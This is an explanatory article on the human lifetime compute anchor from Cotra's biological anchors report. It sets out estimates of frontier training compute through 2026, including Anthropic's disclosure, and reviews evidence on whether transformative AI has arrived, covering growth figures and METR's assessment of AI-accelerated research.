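# Frontier AI training runs that exceeded human lifetime compute without producing transformative AI

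## The human lifetime anchor and the argument against it

The human lifetime anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, based on how much a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put the brain's total at roughly 1e24 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Cotra gave this anchor only about a 5% probability of being the right guide. It required the least computation of the routes to transformative AI that Cotra considered, so it was the first that could be tested. AI developers have since trained models with hundreds of times 1e24 operations, but AI has not transformed the economy on that scale.

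### Training compute

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to make a model, as distinct from the FLOP the model uses each time someone runs it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as much. Training takes more compute because it consists of running the model over and over on examples and adjusting it a little each time.

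What training adjusts are the model's parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output. A large language model has billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For models of this kind there is a simple rule for the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The network makes a prediction by passing each token forward through its layers. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. A backward pass then computes how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter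 per token.

OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 is a convenient example because its developers published their calculation of its training compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) lists 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by each other and by 6 gives 3.14e23 FLOP.

The rule is an approximation. It leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text, though Brown and colleagues put the omitted compute at under 10% of the total for the models they analysed. Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those N has to be the number used per token.

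When N or D isn't public, outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both methods, because EU law attaches duties to models above certain levels of training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they actually reached. In one of the guidelines' worked examples, a language model with about 1 billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on processors with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. If the chips ran at half their peak, the total is about 6.5e23 FLOP, twice that of GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. A small model can take a lot of compute to train if it is trained on enough data, so a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training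 compute.

The total also depends on which computation is counted. For the most powerful models, the Commission counts pretraining, fine-tuning (further training after pretraining) and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of an older model from which the new one learns. It allows an error of 30% either way, even for a developer with full access to its own records. An error of that size would matter a good deal for a legal threshold but hardly at all in an argument about factors of a hundred or a thousand.

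### The biological anchors report

Forecasts of AI based on the brain's computing power predate deep learning. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Hans Moravec compared the human retina with computer vision programs in 1998, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and predicted that affordable hardware to match it would probably exist in the 2020s. Such forecasts are weak because a computer as powerful as a brain can't do what a brain does without the right program. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra said that earlier forecasters had underestimated how hard it is to find that program. In her report, she tried to estimate how much computation the search would take.

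Machine learning finds programs by training, which takes compute. Cotra asked when a developer might be able to afford enough compute to train a single transformative model. In its summary of the report, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, split this into two questions: how much compute the training would take with the algorithms and architectures of 2020, and when anyone could pay for it, given better algorithms, cheaper computation and larger budgets. The biological anchors are used only to answer the first question.

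*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) considers six hypotheses about how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. The short-, medium- and long-horizon neural network hypotheses assume a model that uses roughly as much computation to run as a brain, and extrapolate its training compute from existing networks. The genome hypothesis does much the same, but gives the model only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other two take their training compute directly from biology: the lifetime hypothesis uses the computation one brain does while growing up, and the evolution hypothesis uses the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons.

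The word "horizon" refers to how much subjective time passes before a learner can tell whether what it did worked. A language model predicting the next word finds out at once. A system playing StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game, and an animal under natural selection may need years. In Cotra's formula for the neural network hypotheses, training compute is the product of three quantities:

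training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons)

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The number of horizons is in effect the number of data points, and it grows with the number of parameters. The calculation resembles the 6 × N × D rule in that it multiplies the compute per unit of experience by the amount of experience. But a single data point may now be a whole game or a whole year, which is why the medians for the three neural network hypotheses range from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP. Cotra's estimate for evolution was about 1e41 FLOP.

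Cotra gave the most weight, 30%, to the medium-horizon hypothesis and the least, 5%, to the lifetime hypothesis, and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. After adding projections of what developers could afford, the report put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100, according to Holden Karnofsky's summary in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, also stressed that all these numbers assume computing power is the bottleneck, so that a developer who could pay for the training would probably get transformative AI.

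The framework is still in use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls it the most mechanistically rigorous approach to forecasting human-level AI, but notes critics' objection that biological anchors may not capture the computation that matters for intelligence.

### The lifetime figure

The lifetime figure itself takes one line:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

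Cotra took a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as the time an intelligent person needs to get from infancy to peak productivity. Counting from conception would not materially change the figure.

The speed of 1e15 FLOP/s comes from Carlsmith's report, for which he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. The simplest argument for it is based on the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, each passes a signal about once a second, and simulating one signal might take between 1 and 10 FLOP. Multiplying these gives roughly 1e15 FLOP/s. Neurons may well do more complicated processing internally, but as Cotra pointed out to Filan, there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the processing in each neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much compute as the processing at each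 synapse before it dominated the total.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, though he also considered values a hundred times higher or lower plausible. His estimate does not depend on neurons doing anything resembling floating-point arithmetic. Saying that a brain "performs 1e24 FLOP" by the age of 32 means that a computer with that budget could, with the right program, do the same work.

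The lifetime figure is an estimate of the human brain's computation. Under the lifetime anchor hypothesis, training a transformative model should take a similar amount of compute, because machine learning algorithms should be about as efficient as human learning. Cotra then allowed for the shortcomings of 2020 algorithms, which put her median under the hypothesis at 1,000 times the lifetime figure.

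### The argument

With the terms in place, the case against the anchor goes as follows.

1. Developers have trained models with more compute than the lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP.
2. Transformative AI has not followed.
3. If the lifetime anchor were right, transformative AI would have followed.

So the anchor is wrong, or current algorithms learn much less efficiently than people do.

Cotra made an early version of this argument. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019 produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, using about 1e23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if a transformative model could be trained for that price, or for a few orders of magnitude more, some well-funded company would probably have trained one already, or at least built something with a massive economic impact. This was one of her main reasons for giving the lifetime hypothesis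 so little weight.

Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander argued more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that the lifetime figure is only slightly above the compute used to train GPT-3, and that if human-level AI were that easy, "we should have hit it by accident" on the way to GPT-4. He concluded that the estimate was missing something and suggested it was evolution, since the structure of the human brain carries assumptions from birth about what to look for in the world and how to use it.

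Other writers accept the lifetime figure and use it to compare the efficiency of AI training with that of human learning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a model trained with 1e29 FLOP, if it were as capable as a human, would be 100,000 times less efficient in training than a person, who uses 1e24 FLOP. The calculation assumes that the lifetime figure fairly measures the compute human learning requires, which Alexander doubted.

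The two halves of the conclusion can therefore both be true. The lifetime hypothesis assumes that machines learn about as efficiently as people, so evidence of a large gap in efficiency is also a reason to reject the hypothesis. But the anchor could also fail because 1e24 is a bad estimate of the brain's computation, or because it leaves out what evolution contributed, and neither failure would be strong evidence about how efficiently machine learning algorithms use data and compute.

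Each premise is open to dispute. The claim that training runs have passed the lifetime figure relies on estimates of the brain's computation that could be off by a factor of a hundred, and on outside estimates of training compute for models whose developers don't publish it. The apparent absence of transformative AI may be due to the time businesses take to adopt new technology, so a sufficiently capable model might exist before any change appears in the growth statistics.

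The hardest part of the argument to assess is whether these runs contradict the anchor's prediction. Cotra's median was 1,000 times the lifetime figure, with a long tail above that, so a run that only just passes 1e24 FLOP does not contradict the hypothesis. But her numbers assume the algorithms of 2020, and algorithms have since improved. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander argued that she had badly underestimated how fast they would improve. If so, a recent training run is equivalent to a larger run with 2020 algorithms, which makes it a stronger test of the anchor. Cotra also told Filan that a developer able to afford the compute might still lack the data, or the environments in which a model could practise the relevant tasks.

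## Which training runs passed the human lifetime figure

AI developers first trained a model with more than 1e24 FLOP, the human lifetime figure, in late 2021 or early 2022. The largest run with a public compute estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 500 times the lifetime figure. The table lists some of the runs above that figure, with their compute in FLOP and in human lifetimes.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetimes | Basis of the figure |
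|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | 2019 | about 1e23 | 0.1 | outside estimate |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1e23 | 0.3 | published parameters and tokens |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6e23 | 0.9 | published parameters and tokens |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 2.5 | published parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 21 | outside estimate from hardware and training time |
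| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 38 | published parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 460 | outside estimate from hardware and training time |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5e26 | 500 | outside estimate |

GPT-3 used about a third of the human lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP. It is unclear whether Megatron-Turing NLG or PaLM was the first model to pass that figure. Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens give 8.6e23 FLOP under the 6 × N × D rule, which leaves out attention. If the true total was at least 17% higher, Megatron-Turing NLG was first. PaLM, which came six months later, had slightly more parameters and nearly three times as many training tokens, so it clearly exceeded the lifetime figure.

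Published figures are enough to support the first premise of the argument. Meta disclosed the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of text it was trained on, about 15.6 trillion tokens, which is enough to calculate that its training took 38 lifetimes of compute. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 1e25 FLOP to train, or ten lifetimes, and 22 more that might have.

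Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP. The gap between Grok 3 and Grok 4 in the table is too small to mean much, given the uncertainty in both figures.

The largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or a little over fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. If the largest known run had kept growing fivefold a year after July 2025, it would have reached about 5e27 FLOP by December 2026. But in September 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Either growth has slowed or developers now disclose too little for anyone to estimate their largest runs.

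### How outsiders estimate undisclosed runs

When a company doesn't disclose how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on, the next best evidence of its training compute is usually the hardware used. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from its chips and training time, and did the same for Grok 3 with the help of public statements by xAI and Musk. Epoch rates the Grok 3 estimate as high-precision and the GPT-4 estimate as low-precision.

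Remarks by other developers sometimes provide a check on compute estimates. Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Yet Inflection had reported 1e25 FLOP for its previous model, Inflection-2, which scored worse on a range of benchmarks. Epoch assumed that the newer model used at least as much compute as the older one. If so, GPT-4 used at least 2.5e25 FLOP. That minimum is about 20% above Epoch's estimate, which is close for figures of this kind.

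Estimates based on cost are much less precise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If this means $40 million, it buys 10 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip at $4 per hour. If the chips reach 30% of their peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the total is about 1.1e25 FLOP. But the remark could also mean $80 million, which buys 40 million chip-hours at $2 per hour. If the chips also reach half their peak and work with 8-bit numbers, which they process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the total is 1.4e26 FLOP. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, and their totals differ by a factor of 13. Epoch's estimate is 3.6e25 FLOP.

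The 8-bit case also shows a weakness of FLOP as a unit, which is that an 8-bit operation counts the same as a more precise 16-bit one. Two companies could run identical chips for the same number of hours and report totals that differ by a factor of two because one used 8-bit numbers and the other used 16-bit numbers.

For some models the only evidence is how well they perform. Epoch then works backwards from benchmark scores:

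1. It collects scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates the score to training compute.
3. It reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each benchmark, and takes the median.

To test this method, Epoch removed models with known compute from the data one at a time and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. One of the worst was 4.6e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that actually took 1.0e24, almost exactly one human lifetime of compute. For Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6e25 FLOP instead of 3.8e25.

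These errors may not cancel out across models. As algorithms improve, a new model can match an older one's score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the new model's compute. Epoch tried to limit this problem by excluding relatively inefficient models from the fit. For the same reason, it declined to estimate compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it had estimated this way.

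Epoch also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation when used, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example. Most leading models now work this way, which removes the main fallback for estimating the undisclosed runs of 2026 and probably helps explain why Epoch's record is more than a year old.

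Errors in these estimates are too small to cast doubt on the claim that developers have passed 1e24 FLOP. Even if Epoch's figure for GPT-4 were five times too high, GPT-4 would still have used four times the human lifetime figure. The errors matter more for claims about which models passed 1e26. Epoch estimates that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, used 1.5e26 FLOP, but it labels the figure speculative and considers anything from 5e25 to 2e26 likely.

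### Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders can rarely check their guesses about training compute, but in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that "most of the Claude models we released this year" had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and that "in many cases they used considerably less". McCandlish added that these included models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

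Accounts differ on where the statement appeared. Two Chinese reports, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), attribute it to McCandlish, and 机器之心 says it came from a post on X. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, attribute it to Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article that Anthropic published on the same day, December 4. But another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, corrected backslashN by quoting the sentence with a link to McCandlish's post, so the post is the more likely source.

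According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified in a second post that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful outputs. Without this clarification, the statement would mean much less, because developers now use a great deal of compute on this stage and a company could honestly report a small number for pretraining alone.

A developer can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and conventions such as the European Commission's exclude the larger model's training compute from the smaller model's total. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 benefited from the pretraining of Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model. If so, and if Anthropic counts compute as the Commission does, the total for Opus 4.8 would leave out part of the compute behind it.

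According to IT之家, McCandlish also used the figures to argue that a regulatory threshold of 1e26 FLOP would miss some capable models, and that the threshold for large developers should be 1e25. A company making that case has a reason to stress how little compute its models need. But McCandlish said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, and that publishing the figures would put it at some competitive disadvantage. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their data. If that is right, we can infer little from the 1e26 limit about the models of OpenAI, Google or xAI.

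The disclosure showed that at least one careful outside estimate had been too high. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series took about 3e26 FLOP, based partly on what the models seemed to cost to run. After McCandlish's post, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used about half as much hardware as he had thought and had trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Each change halves the estimate, reducing it to about 7.5e25 FLOP, or 75 lifetimes.

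The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Claude Mythos is the most likely one. An estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, puts its training compute at about 1e27 FLOP. The calculation starts with the roughly 300 megawatts that an AI company might have devoted to one training run in late 2025. That would power about 200,000 H100 chips, which can together perform 4e20 8-bit operations per second. In three months at 40% of peak speed, they would perform 1.3e27 operations.

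This is an estimate of what Anthropic could have done, and the company may have used fewer chips or trained for less time. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov used a lower figure of 3e26 for Claude Fable 5.0, which he groups with Mythos as a probable exception to McCandlish's statement. This figure is also a supposition, but it takes the disclosure into account. A range of 300 to 1,300 lifetimes therefore seems fair for Anthropic's largest run so far, and Mythos may well have taken less compute than Grok 4. Nesov expects about 1.5e27 for the model that Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January 2027.

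Anthropic could have afforded much larger training runs than most of those it chose to do. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that the company spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026. At $2 per hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak, a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. A run using a human lifetime of compute would cost about $1.4 million. Anthropic couldn't have put all of its spending into one model, because the budget also has to cover serving customers, experiments and generating training data.

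In an early 2025 statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Some probably are, but most of the Claude models of 2026 remained below 1e26 FLOP, and Anthropic attributes much of their improvement to better algorithms.

### Why the largest run need not give the strongest model

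If some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, they took less than a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Training compute is a poor guide to which of two models is better, at least when different companies trained them at different times.

Even within a single company, a stronger model does not always take more compute to train. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the stronger GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train, though OpenAI has published neither total. The difference is probably due to how OpenAI divided the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

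GPT-4.5 was mainly an attempt to improve on GPT-4 with more pretraining. But OpenAI had found with o1 that a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could greatly improve a model's reasoning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that this part of o1's training probably used less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. At that point, extra compute improved a model much more when used for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

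Reinforcement learning also takes less compute on a model with fewer parameters, because the model has to attempt each problem many times and each attempt requires less computation. A developer with a fixed budget and a deadline may therefore get a better result from a medium-sized model with a lot of reinforcement learning than from a very large one with little.

Anthropic's comparison of OpenAI's models fits this account. According to Radar Digital, GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the reasoning model o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines the results of many tests (137 against 149). Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, so the exact 12-point gap may not be reliable. The index also rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in the pretraining result.

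This advantage may shrink as reasoning training grows. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If reasoning training starts with a tenth of the pretraining compute, it needs only one tenfold increase to catch up. After that, a developer can't add much more reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total compute.

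The largest runs aren't always the most useful ones to examine for the lifetime anchor argument. Grok 4 shows how much compute a developer has used without producing transformative AI, while the Claude models of 2026 show what a developer could achieve with under 100 human lifetimes of compute.

### How the brain estimate changes the result

The lifetime figure used so far, 1e24 FLOP, assumes that the brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considered values from 1e13 to 1e17 plausible, a 10,000-fold range. The errors in most estimates of training compute are much smaller. The next table uses the runs in the first table to show when developers passed the lifetime figure for different values in Carlsmith's range.

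| Brain (FLOP/s) | Lifetime figure (FLOP) | When a run passed it | Grok 4 in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | by 2019 (AlphaStar took ten times as much) | 50,000 |
| 1e14 | 1e23 | 2019 or 2020 (AlphaStar about equalled it, GPT-3 passed it) | 5,000 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 2021 or 2022 (Megatron-Turing NLG or PaLM) | 500 |
| 1e16 | 1e25 | 2023 (GPT-4) | 50 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 2025 (Grok 3) | 5 |

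The dates are close together because training compute has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a brain estimate ten times higher postpones the passing date by only about 17 months. The length of a lifetime matters even less. Counting 18 years of learning instead of 32 lowers the central figure to about 5.7e23 FLOP, which Megatron-Turing NLG would have passed but GPT-3 would not.

For every value in the table, at least one developer has trained a model with more compute than a human lifetime. The premise that training runs have passed the lifetime figure would be false only if the brain performs the equivalent of more than 5e17 FLOP/s, since a billion seconds at that speed would match Grok 4's training compute. This is possible. Carlsmith gave a probability of up to 10% that the brain needs more than 1e21 FLOP/s, though he thought it unlikely. At 1e21 FLOP/s, a lifetime would be 1e30 FLOP,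 about 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute.

The number of runs past the figure, and how far past it they have gone, depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 1e15 FLOP/s, dozens of models have used more than ten lifetimes of compute, and developers have had more than four years since PaLM to learn what such models can do. At 1e17, GPT-4 used about a fifth of a lifetime, and most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than one. The premise would then depend on a few very large runs from 2025 and 2026, most of them known only from outside estimates. The absence of transformative AI would be weak evidence against the anchor, because companies would have had less than two years to try out models of the required size, and the best models might not be that large.

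At the low end of the range, 1e13 FLOP/s, by contrast, AlphaStar would already have used ten lifetimes of compute in 2019 to learn a single video game. That was before Cotra wrote her report, so the hypothesis that one lifetime of compute was enough for transformative AI with the algorithms of the time would have been doubtful from the start.

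## Whether transformative AI has failed to arrive

As of December 2026, economic growth is nowhere near the level in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, so the second premise is true by that definition. But "transformative AI has not followed" could mean that AI can't match people at any important task, can't do most of the work people do, hasn't changed the growth rate, or that businesses don't use it widely. The premise is false if it is about skill at particular tasks, because AI now beats experts at some of them. Whether it is true in the other senses depends on the definition and partly on the date.

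### Definitions

In Part 1 of her report, Cotra quantified the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, during which the world economy's growth rate rose about tenfold. A similar change now would raise growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%, and the world economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23.

Cotra meant this definition to cover software that would speed up growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. A program could therefore count as transformative before growth rises, as long as adoption is the only thing missing. Growth statistics can reveal such a program only after a delay.

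Holden Karnofsky had earlier defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, without giving a growth rate. His summary of Cotra's report focused on one way this could happen, which he called PASTA: AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Because PASTA is defined by what AI can do, a company could have such a system for months while the growth figures still looked ordinary.

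### Growth and productivity

Cotra's definition concerns the world economy, but the United States is a sensible place to start because its companies train most of the leading models. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25. An annual rate compounds one quarter's growth over four quarters, so output grew by about 1.1% in those three months. At an annual rate of 30%, it would have grown by 6.8%.

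Business investment in AI infrastructure accounts for part of that growth. Building a data centre adds to output even if the models it runs never make another business more productive. The 4.3% therefore partly reflects companies' spending on AI rather than economic gains from using it.

Productivity is a better test, because output per hour of human labour should rise sharply if AI were doing a large share of people's work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Official statistics leave out some benefits, such as free advice from a chatbot, but a tenfold rise in growth would very likely show up in them.

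### What AI can do in 2026

The growth figures are a poor guide to what AI can do. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. On December 2 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. A team of AI agents produced the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies very large numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible.

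Few people could match these mathematical results, but mathematics suits current training methods unusually well because a computer can check a proof and reward a model for a correct one. Most jobs involve poorly defined goals, other people or physical objects, and success at proofs is weak evidence that a model can handle those.

AI research is a broader test, and it matters more to the forecast because faster AI research could bring PASTA sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of their research and development done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported Anthropic's own estimate that Claude had led less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August,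 under human supervision.

The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still led about three quarters of the work. Measures of output can also exaggerate what AI contributes. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic called an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Forecasters disagree about how far AI is from being able to do most work. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecasting project, and the forecaster Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil still expects that by next year AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. Neither thinks AI can already do everything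 people do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on AI research comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the project but did not pay it.

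METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

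When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on released models alone, one could argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

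Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR's baseline for comparison begins a month earlier, so the doubling at Anthropic probably came on top of this industry-wide acceleration.

METR attributed most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

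Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be so, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it.

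Anthropic would meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration if its models were improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI was plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that it already has. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

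METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

#### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra also estimated how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If compute and algorithms each used to account for half of the progress, algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to account for two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large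 the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

Better algorithms take experiments as well as researchers' time. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute for experiments, a rate two to three times higher requires four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because the easier improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic employees have informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but people often misjudge their own productivity. The formula is also very simple, and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

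If the estimate is roughly right, a tenfold gain in research labour has only doubled the rate at which one company's models improve. Similar bottlenecks exist in the rest of the economy, where new products also need factories, trials and customers. Some workers can therefore become enormously more productive while the economy grows at an ordinary rate.

### How widely businesses use AI

Revenue gives a rough idea of how much people use AI. Willison (2026) quotes figures from the Financial Times that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. Their combined revenue is about a tenth of one percent of world output, which is well over $100 trillion a year. Anthropic told investors that 6,000 of its customers spend at least $100,000 a year.

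Competition keeps prices down, so AI may be worth much more to customers than they pay for it, and revenue is at best a lower bound on its value. But even a value of ten times revenue would be only about 1% of world output.

The share could grow quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized eightfold rate in 2026. Another three years at the 2025 rate would bring that revenue to about a tenth of today's world economy. That rate may well not last, but at such rates an industry can go from being too small to affect world growth to dominating it within a few years.

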